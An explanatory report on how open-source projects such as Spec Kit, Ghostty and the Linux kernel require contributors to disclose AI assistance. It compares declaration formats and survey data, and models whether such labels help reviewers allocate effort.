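# Disclosure of AI assistance in open-source projects as a precedent for AI developers' code and safety evidence

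## The disclosure rule in Spec Kit and where it came from

In open-source software, an AI disclosure rule requires contributors to declare whether AI helped them produce the work they submit. Many projects adopted such rules in 2025 and early 2026, after coding assistants had made plausible code easy to write and given reviewers far more to read. Spec Kit, a programming toolkit from GitHub, has one of the more detailed rules, and its wording closely resembles an earlier rule from Ghostty, a terminal program. The idea could also apply to companies that build AI models, since they now use those models to write code and to help produce the evidence that the models are safe.

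### How a project takes in work

An open-source project publishes its source code under a licence that lets anyone read, copy and change it. Maintainers run the project and decide which changes go in. A contributor is anyone who submits a change, often a volunteer the maintainers have never met. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, the contributor copies the code, changes and tests the copy, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the project. A maintainer reads the changed lines, may run them, and asks for any corrections. The maintainer then either merges the change, making it part of the software that everyone else downloads, or closes the request. Bug reports and suggestions are submitted separately, as "issues".

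Writing a change used to take long enough to deter most careless contributions. Mitchell Hashimoto (mitchellh, 2026), who created Ghostty, called this "natural effort-based backpressure" in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* and wrote that AI agents had eliminated it. According to codenote's chronology of project policies, *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, generating a contribution now takes seconds instead of hours or days, while reviewing one has become harder because tidy code used to be some sign of useful code and no longer is.

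Maintainers of other projects report similar problems. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected the written AI rules of 67 prominent open-source projects and the discussions around them, and found that maintainers most consistently described review as the bottleneck. The maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, had received submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat" but did nothing they were supposed to do. Experienced contributors add to the review load too. A member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with the coding agent Claude Code, and more than 80 developers then petitioned for a project-wide ban on AI-assisted contributions.

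There are fewer figures on bad submissions than complaints about them. Hashimoto estimated that bad submissions to Ghostty had risen tenfold or more. In an interview, SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, he recalled getting perhaps one bad pull request every six months before AI and said it now felt like one every other week, which is thirteen times as many. Both figures are one maintainer's impression.

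### What Spec Kit's rule requires

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit that September as a remedy for "vibe-coding", the habit of describing a goal to an AI coding agent and taking whatever code comes back. A developer who uses the toolkit first writes a specification of what the software should do. The work then moves to a plan, a list of tasks and finally code, and each stage produces a document that the next stage uses. By May 2026, GitHub counted more than 200 contributors to Spec Kit and over 106,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again.

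Spec Kit's contributors therefore mostly program with AI already, and the contributing guide lists a coding agent among the prerequisites. In the guide's section on AI, as it stood in March 2026, the maintainers "welcome and encourage" AI tools and credit them with helping to generate code, detect issues and define features, then set out the obligations.

Contributors must disclose any AI assistance in the pull request or issue, whether it came from an agent or a chatbot such as ChatGPT. They must also state the extent of the help, and the guide gives documentation comments and generated code as contrasting examples. If an AI writes their replies to the reviewer, they must disclose that too. A maintainer who asks why a function works as it does is partly trying to find out whether the contributor knows, and a model's answer doesn't show that.

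Trivial spacing and typo fixes are exempt if they affect only small parts of the code or short phrases. The exemption depends on the size of the change, not on how much of it the AI did. Contributors must disclose that an AI tool changed a single line of logic, but not that it corrected a misspelt comment.

The guide's two sample declarations show that a brief disclosure can be enough. One is a single sentence naming GitHub Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, as the main author of the pull request. In the other, a contributor says they "consulted ChatGPT to understand the codebase" but wrote the whole solution by hand, so the rule covers help with understanding code as well as writing it. Neither sample includes a model version, a prompt or a list of affected files.

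Declaring AI use does not get a change accepted. The maintainers also expect contributors to have tested the change themselves and to understand it, to explain why Spec Kit needs it, to supply test cases or examples, and to add some analysis of their own. They reserve the right to close three sorts of submission:

- changes that nobody has tested
- generic suggestions that meet no specific need of the project
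- bulk submissions with no sign of human review or understanding

People who keep sending low-effort AI work may also lose the ability to contribute. The grounds for closing do not include AI use or a missing declaration.

Spec Kit's maintainers give two reasons for the rule. Failing to disclose AI use is "first and foremost rude" to the humans who read the pull request, and it leaves them unable to tell how much scrutiny to apply. Yang and colleagues quote the scrutiny clause and interpret the rule as review calibration (adjusting the amount of checking to how likely the work is to be faulty) rather than moral signalling. This fairly describes the clause they quote, but the maintainers listed rudeness as their first reason.

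Calibration makes sense only if AI use is associated with faults. Spec Kit's maintainers think it is, but they attribute code that nobody can reasonably maintain mostly to AI working without human supervision or expertise. They therefore need to know whether a competent person checked the work. AI use is a rough indicator of that, and the further requirements to state the extent of AI use and provide tests and an explanation make the indication more reliable. Whether reviewers treat declared work differently is a separate empirical question.

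### Ghostty's rule of August 2025 and what replaced it

Ghostty's requirement predates Spec Kit's. Hashimoto introduced it on 19 August 2025, two weeks before GitHub announced Spec Kit, and the guide for an early release of Spec Kit, version 0.0.2, had no section on AI.

Hashimoto wrote that disclosure would help maintainers assess "how much attention to give a PR" (pull request). He tries to coach inexperienced contributors until their change is fit to merge, and he saw no need to make that effort for "just an AI on the other side". Declaring heavy AI use invites closer reading at Spec Kit, but at Ghostty it could also make the maintainer less willing to coach the contributor.

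According to SpecStory, about half of Ghostty's pull requests disclosed AI help within weeks. SpecStory gives no count behind the figure, and it has an interest in the subject because it develops software for recording AI coding sessions. Still, the true share of pull requests made with AI help was probably higher, since few contributors would have had a reason to claim help they had not used, and some who did use it presumably didn't disclose it.

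On 22 January 2026 Hashimoto published a separate and much stricter policy. Outside contributors could now use AI only for issues that the maintainers had already accepted. Ghostty would immediately close any other pull request with AI-generated content, and would ban people who submitted bad AI work. Contributors still had to disclose their AI use, including the tool and how much they had used it. One commenter suggested that naming the model would be more useful, since some tools can run several. Hashimoto replied that he did not much care which model it was and mainly wanted to know about the AI use itself. He added that he planned to require full transcripts, matched to the lines they produced, once enough tools could supply them.

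Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* also requires contributors to be able to explain, without AI tools, their changes and how those changes interact with the rest of the program. They may use AI to draft issues and discussion posts if a human reviews and edits the text, but they may not submit AI-generated images, video or audio. The policy exempts Ghostty's maintainers from all these rules because they have "proven themselves trustworthy". The maintainers use AI a good deal, and the policy says the problem is "the people, not the tools". In February 2026 the project restricted contributions further. It now automatically closes a newcomer's pull requests unless a maintainer has vouched for that person, and it keeps a public list of repeat offenders.

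A new policy superseded the disclosure rule after only five months. The most likely explanation is that declarations helped Hashimoto sort submissions but did little to reduce their number. Ghostty ran no comparison, though, so nobody can say how many bad submissions it would have had without the rule.

### Shared wording

Kirill Bulatov's *Add a "mandatory PR contents" section in the contribution docs* added a disclosure rule to the contributing guide of the code editor Zed. Bulatov noted that the passage was "inspired by (and paraphrased from)" Ghostty's notice. Contributors must disclose any kind of AI assistance, state its extent, and disclose AI-generated replies, but they need not mention trivial tab-completion of single keywords or short phrases. Spec Kit's rule has the same four parts in the same order. The two rules differ mainly in the exemption, which covers a kind of AI use (autocomplete)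 in Zed's rule and a kind of change in Spec Kit's. Read literally, Spec Kit's rule would require a contributor to declare that an autocomplete tool had finished one variable name in an otherwise handwritten feature.

Spec Kit's guide has an even closer match with Hashimoto's pull request of August 2025, as excerpted by freetonik in *GitHub Discussion on Requiring AI Tool Disclosure for Code Contributions*. Both contain a sentence beginning "In a perfect world, AI assistance would produce equal or higher quality work", and the sentence after it is also the same until its final words. Hashimoto's version ends with AI "generating slop", while Spec Kit's has a milder remark about code that people cannot maintain.

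Biome, a tool that formats and checks web code, shares other parts of the text. Biome's *Contributing* and Spec Kit's guide have the same sample declaration about consulting ChatGPT. Their samples about the main author differ only in the product, which is Claude Code in Biome's and GitHub Copilot in Spec Kit's. Biome's maintainers also give a similar reason for disclosure, that it helps reviewers apply "the right level of scrutiny". The closest matches are the rules of Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and Agent Skills, a project for reusable AI agent instructions. Both repeat Spec Kit's welcome to AI tools and its main clauses almost word for word, apart from the project's name and a few examples.

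This much overlap is very unlikely to be chance, but only Zed's borrowing is documented. Spec Kit's guide does not credit Ghostty, and the wording alone does not show whether its maintainers worked from Ghostty's notice, Biome's or some other copy.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that 51% of the 118 AI policies it identified among popular GitHub projects require disclosure. If many of those projects adapted their rule from another project's, the figure is good evidence that maintainers find the rule reasonable and easy to adopt, but weaker evidence that they each tried it and found that it worked.

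### Three approaches to AI contributions

Yang and colleagues distinguish three broad approaches, and disclosure belongs to one of them. They started from the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub, found 37 projects with explicit AI rules, and followed links from those to 30 more. They did not set out to measure how common each approach is, so the counts describe only their sample.

| Approach | Projects (of 67) | What maintainers decide | Examples |
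|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 14 | Whether AI-generated work may enter at all | QEMU, NetBSD |
| Boundaries with accountability | 40 | On what AI-specific conditions it may enter | llama.cpp, CloudNativePG |
| Quality first | 13 | Whether the work meets the ordinary standard, however made | curl, Oh My Zsh |

Projects that prohibit AI work often do so for legal reasons. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, declines AI-generated contributions because their copyright status is unsettled, and careful review would not settle it. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, allow AI in an assisting role and require contributors to disclose all use of it. At Oh My Zsh, a collection of command-line add-ons, the maintainers hold contributors accountable for the result and are "not interested in policing tooling".

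Yang and colleagues assigned projects to the second approach if they had created conditions specific to AI, and to the third if they had restated standards that apply to everyone. Spec Kit's disclosure rule puts it in the second group. Its grounds for closing a submission would suit the third, since an untested change or a generic suggestion is equally unhelpful when a person wrote it. Such mixtures are common. Yang and colleagues found material elements of more than one approach in 23 of the 67 projects, and the two researchers who classified the projects disagreed mostly about the boundary between the second and third approaches.

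Quality-first maintainers have a real argument against disclosure: a reviewer has to establish that the code is sound in any case, so naming the tool adds nothing. But reviewers never have time to check everything equally, and a declaration saves them from guessing how a submission was produced before they decide how to handle it. Yang and colleagues count this as the main benefit. They list as drawbacks the extra reporting for contributors and the concern that maintainers will treat work marked as AI-assisted differently. How useful a declaration is therefore depends on how scarce review time is, and on how much AI use predicts about the work once the reviewer has seen the tests and the explanation.

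### Extending the rule to AI developers

An AI developer (a company that builds AI models) could adopt a similar rule and declare what part its own models played in its code, safety cases and audit evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety evidence is the test results, analyses and reports offered to support a claim that a model is safe. Audit evidence is the records and results an outside assessor uses to judge the developer or its model, and it may include some of the same material. If a model wrote the software that ran a safety test, graded the answers or drafted the report, the developer would declare it, and reviewers could look harder at those parts. The roles are different inside a company, however. In open source, a stranger makes the declaration to a maintainer who is free to refuse the work. An AI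 developer employs both the author and the reviewer, owns the model that helped, and wants the work to pass. Its staff most closely resemble Ghostty's own maintainers, who do not have to declare anything.

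## What contributors must declare, and where

An AI disclosure rule must specify how much AI use requires a declaration, what the contributor must write and where, and who is responsible for the work. Projects differ on all of these points, so a contributor who fully complies with one project's rule can break another's.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but ...* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) is the largest survey so far and extends the earlier study of 118 policies. The three researchers searched the 2,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found rules on AI for contributors in 245 of them. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, and classified all 281 by hand, each taking a third. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgments.

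Of the 281 policies, 137 (48.8%) require disclosure, 13 (4.6%) explicitly do not, and 131 (46.6%) give no guidance. The search found no AI policy for most popular projects, so fewer than 7% of all the projects examined require disclosure. A larger share of the policies, 67.3%, call for a high level of human involvement, meaning that the contributor must review, understand, test or be able to explain what they submit.

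These figures will soon be out of date. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy from the top 10,000 repositories. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half. Commit messages clearly explained the reason for 31 changes, seven of which concerned disclosure rules.

### When a declaration is due

The broadest rules cover any use of AI. RustPython, a version of the Python language written in Rust, requires contributors to disclose "all AI usage in any form", and the machine-learning library Keras requires disclosure from anyone who used a coding agent "in any capacity". Contributors don't have to decide whether their use is worth reporting, but they must disclose a great deal that no reviewer needs to know. When Linux developers debated disclosure in 2025, Sasha Levin asked whether code completion would count, according to the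 Linux news site LWN. They still had no agreed answer a year later, when a participant in a July 2026 thread asked what level of assistance called for a declaration. The first examples on the participant's list of levels were a patch that an LLM (large language model) had written in one go and an LLM-written patch that the contributor had then carefully reviewed.

Other projects set a threshold. Actual Budget, a personal finance program, asks for a declaration only if AI generated "a significant portion" of an issue, a pull request or its code. Hora and colleagues found that words like "significant", "substantial" and "meaningful" are fairly common in disclosure policies. Such wording avoids trivial declarations but leaves the decision to the contributor, who may have reasons to think the AI's share was modest.

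The maintainers of Godot, a game engine, have tried to define "substantial code" by the amount of code, its complexity, the contributor's experience with Godot, the area of the codebase and the risk of merging the change. They presume that anything under 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise. The line count is the only measure a contributor can apply without knowing the maintainers' opinion. Because experience also counts, 40 lines could be substantial from a newcomer but not from a regular contributor.

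Godot's maintainers justify the figure of 15 partly by copyright, on the view that such short changes cannot attract it. That may be a sensible limit for a legal question, but it is a poor guide to danger, since one wrong line in a permission check can open a security hole. The presumption is at least rebuttable. (The wording is also slightly inconsistent: it describes changes of "15 lines or less" as generally trivial and then extends the presumption only to those under 15, which leaves a change of exactly 15 lines in doubt.)

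### What the declaration contains

Hora and colleagues counted 122 requirements about content. Of these, 56 are for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the name of the tool, 16 for the extent of use and nine for the model version. One policy requires contributors to identify the AI-generated code. A single policy can account for several of these requirements, and nine policies require both the tool's name and the extent of use. At most nine policies in the sample require the model version.

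"Extent" is hard to state in a comparable way, and a few projects have replaced free description with a choice of three levels:

- PicoClaw, an AI assistant, distinguishes "fully AI-generated" work, which the contributor reviewed and validated, from "mostly AI-generated" work, which they modified significantly. Its third level is "mostly human-written".
- Kornia, a computer-vision library, uses "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". Autocomplete counts as assistance, and a pull request is AI-generated if an agent produced most of it.
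- SHAP, a library for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, has instructions that make the coding agent Claude record its own part as "autonomous", "assisted" or "advised".

The scales measure different things, though they look alike. PicoClaw's measures how much the human changed the AI's output afterwards, Kornia's how much the AI produced, and SHAP's who directed the work. If a user tells Claude exactly how to restructure a function and Claude writes every line, SHAP would record the code as "assisted", while Kornia would class it as "AI-generated". PicoClaw's lowest level covers both contributors who took suggestions from an AI and contributors who used none, so a reviewer who sees that level cannot tell whether AI was involved. Kornia's maintainers concede that the line between assisted and generated work can be fuzzy and promise not to penalise anyone for choosing the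 wrong label.

### Where it goes

Of the 105 locations that the policies name for disclosure, 68 are pull request descriptions and 28 are commit messages. The rest are issue descriptions, ordinary comments and comments inside the code. At least 32 of the 137 policies that require disclosure don't specify where to make it. For example, the maintainers of Meilisearch, a search engine, want contributors to disclose any use of generative AI "transparently" but don't specify how.

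The two main places to declare AI assistance are the pull request description and the commit message. Reviewers see the description first, but it stays on the hosting site with the rest of the discussion. Git, the program most projects use to track changes, stores the commit message with the code change, so everyone who copies the project's full history gets it too. A declaration in the commit message is often a commit trailer, a structured line at the end such as `Assisted-by: LLM`. Software can find and count trailers, which is hard to do with free text. FreeCAD, a design program, and Nextcloud, a file-sharing platform, ask for the declaration in both places.

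Projects also disagree about which trailer to use, and some coding agents add a `Co-authored-by` line by default. Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts that line as a declaration. RustPython forbids it and requires `Assisted-by` instead. The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, tell contributors to remove any LLM co-author lines and "take full ownership of every line". Laurent Pinchart, citing LWN, noted in the thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, requires disclosure but forbids both trailers. A contributor who keeps the agent's default would therefore follow Kafka's rule but break those of the other three projects.

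### Who answers for the work

The objection to co-author lines is partly about responsibility, because an AI model can't usefully answer questions or accept blame as an author can. In the survey, 122 of the 281 policies (43.4%) make the human contributor responsible for the submission, including anything an AI produced. The others don't mention responsibility.

Every contributor to the Linux kernel adds a `Signed-off-by` trailer with their own name, a practice that predates AI assistants. The trailer certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the work under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents from adding the trailer because only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the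 licence and take full responsibility for the contribution.

A sign-off identifies someone who is accountable whatever tools they used, while an AI declaration describes how they worked. The kernel's developers had both for several months in 2026, then dropped the declaration.

### The Linux kernel's trailer

Kernel contributors email their changes as patches, and a maintainer who accepts a patch adds it to the shared history. In the 2025 debate, most developers wanted the patch itself to record which tool had helped. LWN reported that Kees Cook, who at first opposed using trailers for this, came to see that they would help in finding every patch a given tool had produced. Steve Rostedt hoped to find patterns in the bugs a tool introduced, and Pinchart was thinking of copyright problems, so all of these uses would come after someone had discovered a fault.

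Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, did not want to single out AI. In *Documentation: Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, Torvalds (2025) wrote that developers had long used tools to rewrite code, and that the rule should require them to say when they used a tool to help with a patch and how they used it.

The kernel's Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 developers, took up the question late in 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the outcome was that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin wrote the policy without committing himself to enforcing it, and it shipped with Linux 7.0. Contributors now had to add a trailer in this form:

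`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

Contributors could list specialised code-analysis tools at the end, but were to leave out basic tools such as editors and compilers. The policy's example was `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`.

Maintainers began to object to this within a few months. On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner opened the thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, complaining that the kernel's history had begun to work like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. He could not see what the project gained from knowing the model, and asked whether anyone planned to publish statistics on it. He would have preferred to abolish disclosure altogether, since most people outside the core group of contributors were ignoring it. As a compromise he proposed the bare line `Assisted-by: LLM`, so that reviewers would still know to look carefully.

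The next day, in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed deleting the whole requirement. He cited patchy compliance, free advertising and the lack of a clear purpose for the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that the trailer was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. He did not care about the model's name: "all I want is the 'signal' that someone is using a LLM". Theodore Ts'o noted that naming the model could be difficult for developers using unreleased products whose names were not public.

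Several people thought the trailer recorded the wrong thing. One suggested that the degree of use mattered much more, and gave sample trailers ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner replied that the maintainers of each part of the kernel could set such rules if they needed them. On 3 July, Pinchart wrote that he would have accepted a trailer that left out the model and added a short note, such as `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases`.

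On 22 July Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated Brauner's compromise for wider approval. In a new posting of *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026) admitted he was nervous about setting policy without a consensus. He also reported that at least one maintainer was stripping `Assisted-by` trailers from patches before applying them, and asked whether removing the model names would be enough to stop this. The practice shows a weakness of disclosing AI assistance in commit messages, since a maintainer can remove a contributor's honest declaration before it enters the permanent record.

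Konstantin Ryabitsev replied to Corbet by proposing that contributors record the model's role. He had found it easy to teach a coding agent to add notes such as `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, where "codegen" means writing the code. These notes avoided advertising and told reviewers how the contributor had used the model. Ryabitsev did not press for his proposal to be included in the same change, and the interim kernel text adopted only the shorter form, with `LLM` in place of the agent and model. The square brackets still held the names of analysis tools.

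At the next Maintainers Summit, on 8 October 2026, the developers agreed to drop the shorter trailer too. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports LWN's count that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle, about 10%, carried an `Assisted-by` trailer. The true share of AI-assisted changes was almost certainly much higher. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used LLMs, but a share of contributors cannot be converted into a compliance rate for patches. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others knew it but did not disclose their AI use. The count would also have missed any trailers that maintainers had removed.

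Under those conditions, a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a missing trailer. Linuxiac reported in *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) that even Kroah-Hartman had come to support removing the requirement. The patch to remove it had not yet been merged on 16 October. The kernel's current AI document no longer includes the attribution section or mentions the trailer, but the rules on human sign-off are unchanged.

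Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. The summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, which does not become part of the code's history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to the change, objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether an LLM introduced a serious defect. It also argues that US copyright in partly AI-generated work depends on disclosing which parts a human wrote. The first objection is sound in principle, but a trailer on a tenth of the changes would have been a poor basis for tracing defects. The trailer never provided the disclosure described in the second, since it marked a whole patch and did not separate generated lines from handwritten ones.

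One kind of declaration remains in the current text. An AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug must state explicitly if it could not reproduce the bug, or could not build or test the fix, because maintainers "waste too much time" on unverified work. This statement is probably more useful than a model's name to a reviewer deciding how closely to read the fix.

### One fix under four policies

Suppose a contributor asks a coding agent to repair a crash, and the agent drafts a 200-line fix. The contributor reproduces the crash on the old code, confirms that the fix prevents it, and submits the fix unchanged. Every policy below calls for a declaration in this case, but the declarations differ considerably.

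| Policy | Declaration | What a reviewer learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RustPython | Tool and extent in the pull request and commit message, with a trailer naming the agent and model version | Which system wrote the fix, and how much of it | Who tested it, unless the contributor adds this |
| Actual Budget | A short note in the pull request that AI generated most of the fix | That AI did a significant part | Tool, model and testing |
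| PicoClaw | The level "fully AI-generated" | That the agent wrote the code and the contributor claims to have reviewed and validated it | Tool, model and the kind of validation |
| Linux kernel, interim text | `Assisted-by: LLM` and the contributor's own sign-off | That an LLM helped somehow, and who is responsible | Model, extent and role |

PicoClaw's label doesn't quite fit, because its definition says the contributor reviews and validates the code, and this contributor has only tested it. It's possible that nobody has read all 200 lines. A careful contributor would disclose that, but none of the three levels covers it.

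Leaving out the model version makes little difference when a fix is first reviewed, because few reviewers know one model's typical mistakes well enough to read its code differently from another's. The omission matters more later, if developers discover that a particular model tends to mishandle errors in a certain way. RustPython's maintainers can then search their history for the model's name and recheck the changes where contributors declared it. A search for the interim kernel trailer would have returned every change declared as LLM-assisted, from translated commit messages to whole drivers.

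Suppose the agent had also written the tests for its fix. If it had misunderstood the cause of the crash, it could easily have repeated the mistake in the tests, which would then pass even though the fault remained. A reviewer who knew the agent had written the tests would want to test the fix independently. `Assisted-by: LLM` doesn't show whether a person or only the agent tested the fix. Ryabitsev's format would use `LLM [codegen]` if a person did and `LLM [codegen, tests]` if only the agent did. However, `LLM [codegen]` would also appear if nobody had tested the fix.

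## How reviewers use a declaration

A declaration improves review only if reviewers treat declared and undeclared work differently. They might spend longer reading declared changes, run them locally or ask for more tests, and spend less time on everything else. A small model gives a rough estimate of how much a project could gain from this and when the gain disappears. It is harder to establish whether reviewers behave this way, because surveys, experiments and project records provide conflicting evidence.

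### A model of review effort

Suppose a change contains a fault with probability p, and a reviewer spends e hours on the change. If the reviewer misses the fault, it causes L hours of later work for the project. Review has diminishing returns, so assume that the probability of missing a fault falls with effort as exp(−ke), where k measures how effective an hour of review is. With k = 1, a reviewer misses 37% of faults after one hour and 14% after two.

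The expected cost of the change, in hours, is the review time plus the expected loss:

C(e) = e + pL exp(−ke)

Further review is worthwhile as long as an extra minute cuts the expected loss by more than a minute. The two are equal when kpL exp(−ke) = 1, which gives the best effort:

e* = (1/k) ln(kpL)

If kpL is 1 or less, the reviewer's best choice is to merge the change without reading it. This is one way to justify Spec Kit's exemption for typo fixes, where L is so small that a declaration could hardly affect how much review is worthwhile. Above 1, riskier changes warrant more review, and each doubling of the fault probability adds the same amount of review time, about 42 minutes when k = 1.

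In a purely illustrative case, k = 1, L = 20, and p is 0.1 for unassisted changes and 0.4 for AI-assisted ones. The reviewer should then spend ln 2, or 0.69 hours, on an unassisted change and ln 8, or 2.08 hours, on an assisted one. If half of all changes are assisted and nobody declares anything, the reviewer faces an average p of 0.25 and should spend ln 5, or 1.61 hours, on every change. With declarations, the average falls to 1.39 hours, which saves about 0.22 hours (13 minutes) per change, or 14% of the review time.

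This saving leaves the share of changes accepted with an undetected fault at 5%. Without declarations, the reviewer checks unassisted work too much and assisted work too little, so the share is 2% for unassisted changes and 8% for assisted ones. With declarations, it is 5% for both. A volunteer project with a fixed amount of review time could instead keep spending an average of 1.61 hours per change and reduce the overall share from 5% to 4%.

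More generally, the saving in review time is 1/k times the difference between the logarithm of the average p and the average logarithm of p. This saving does not depend on L, provided every change is worth reviewing. Declarations therefore save no more review time for a project whose faults are catastrophic than for one whose faults are a nuisance. If review time is fixed, the project with catastrophic faults does gain more, because each extra fault it catches prevents more harm.

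### When the gain disappears

The table keeps k = 1 and L = 20 and varies the other assumptions.

| Situation | Saving per change (hours) |
|---|---|
| Half of changes assisted, all of them declared | 0.22 |
| Half of changes assisted, only half of those declared | 0.05 |
| Half of changes assisted, all declared, but with fault probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 95% of changes assisted, all of them declared | 0.03 |
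| Half of changes assisted, all declared, but AI use has no bearing on faults and the reviewer believes it does | −0.34 |

When 95% of changes are assisted, declarations make little difference to average review time. A reviewer who knows only the overall mix should spend 2.04 hours on each change, and one who sees declarations should spend 2.01 on average. The difference is less than two minutes per change, and it comes from reviewing the few handwritten changes faster. With these fault probabilities, the gain from declarations is largest when about 39% of changes are assisted, and it is zero when none or all of them are.

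The model assumes that reviewers keep noticing the label. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, doubts this. If nearly every change in a codebase carries a label, reviewers may tire of seeing it and find it easy to ignore. The gain could then fade faster than calculated.

Incomplete disclosure does similar damage. If contributors declare only half of their AI-assisted changes, the undeclared changes still include a good deal of AI work, and reviewers can no longer relax much when reading them.

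The gain also depends on how well AI use predicts faults. At fault probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the declaration saves about a minute. The relevant difference is the one that remains after the reviewer has considered the other evidence, such as the size of the change, its tests and the contributor's record. If two changes look equally risky on those grounds, learning that AI wrote one of them may change the reviewer's estimate of its risk very little.

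The last row of the table is the most awkward for supporters of disclosure, because a reviewer who trusts a useless label loses more time than an accurate label saves. In this case, declared and undeclared changes both have p = 0.25, but the reviewer assumes 0.4 for declared work and 0.1 for undeclared work. The reviewer saves 0.22 hours of reading per change but loses 0.56 hours to extra faults, mostly in undeclared work that got too little attention.

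A project can also try to raise k, the effectiveness of each hour of review. If good tests and a clear explanation doubled k, the reviewer in the half-and-half case would save 0.96 hours per change even without declarations, more than four times what accurate declarations save. Jarmak cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking it took less effort, and concludes that a label should link to the tests, the results and the person answerable for the change. A project may start to treat a badge on its own as a substitute for checks.

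### What reviewers say they do

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed account of reviewers' habits. The researchers surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each matching questions about pull requests written by humans and those generated mainly by AI. Almost half had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests.

Of the respondents, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-authored changes, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less. Initially, 64.9% trusted AI work less than human work. Respondents who had reviewed more AI work were only slightly less wary, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain much of the wariness.

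The questionnaire also asked what reviewers would do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in the time available. For human-written changes, 19.4% would block approval until someone had resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% for AI-authored changes. The share who would approve the change and record their doubt was 19.8% for human-written changes and 5.5% for AI-authored ones.

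The model doesn't include an option to block a change, but blocking has an obvious appeal. Blocking returns some of the work to the contributor, who may know where the risky parts are or can at least run more tests. The reviewer also learns something if the contributor can't answer questions about the change.

Respondents also described checking AI work differently:

| Reviewer's answer | Human-written | AI-authored |
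|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justify approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases oneself is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Pauses the review when ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers said they used tests more when checking AI work but were less willing to accept tests as a reason to approve it. This makes sense if they suspect that a model also wrote the tests.

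Reviewers used about three checking methods for both AI work and other work. Rahman and colleagues didn't measure the time reviewers spent, but asked respondents to rank activities by how long each took. Running the code locally ranked higher for AI work, and writing feedback ranked lower. These answers are good evidence that reviewers believe they redistribute their effort, but they can't show that total effort rises.

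The results are also self-reported. Reviewers have a reason to describe themselves as careful, and some of the wording may have encouraged them to do so. One question asked what made AI-authored changes harder to approve, and respondents could select "stricter scrutiny" as a checking method only for AI work. The respondents were people who chose to answer an invitation by email or on LinkedIn. The questions concerned work generated mainly by AI, so the results may not apply to a contributor who declares that a chatbot explained the codebase.

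### What reviewers did in experiments

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known experimental support for labels, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java programs containing faulty code from an early version of GitHub Copilot. They told half of the participants where the code came from, and tracked everyone's eye movements while they looked for and repaired the faults.

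Participants who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed 57.7% of the faults, against 44.6% for those who were not told. They also spent about 23% longer looking at the material and reported greater effort. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said they had not realised the code was AI-generated. This supports disclosure directly, because reviewers can't adjust to AI authorship they haven't noticed.

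The difference in repairs was only just statistically significant, with 14 people in each group. A more basic problem is that all of the code under test was written by Copilot and faulty. The experiment suggests that people look harder after a warning, but it couldn't show whether they would move their effort towards the riskier work in a mixed queue, as calibration requires. The faults are also dated. Copilot had hard-coded the sample answers in one program and given a lion feathers in another. A warning that helped students find mistakes like these may help an experienced reviewer less with the subtler mistakes of current models.

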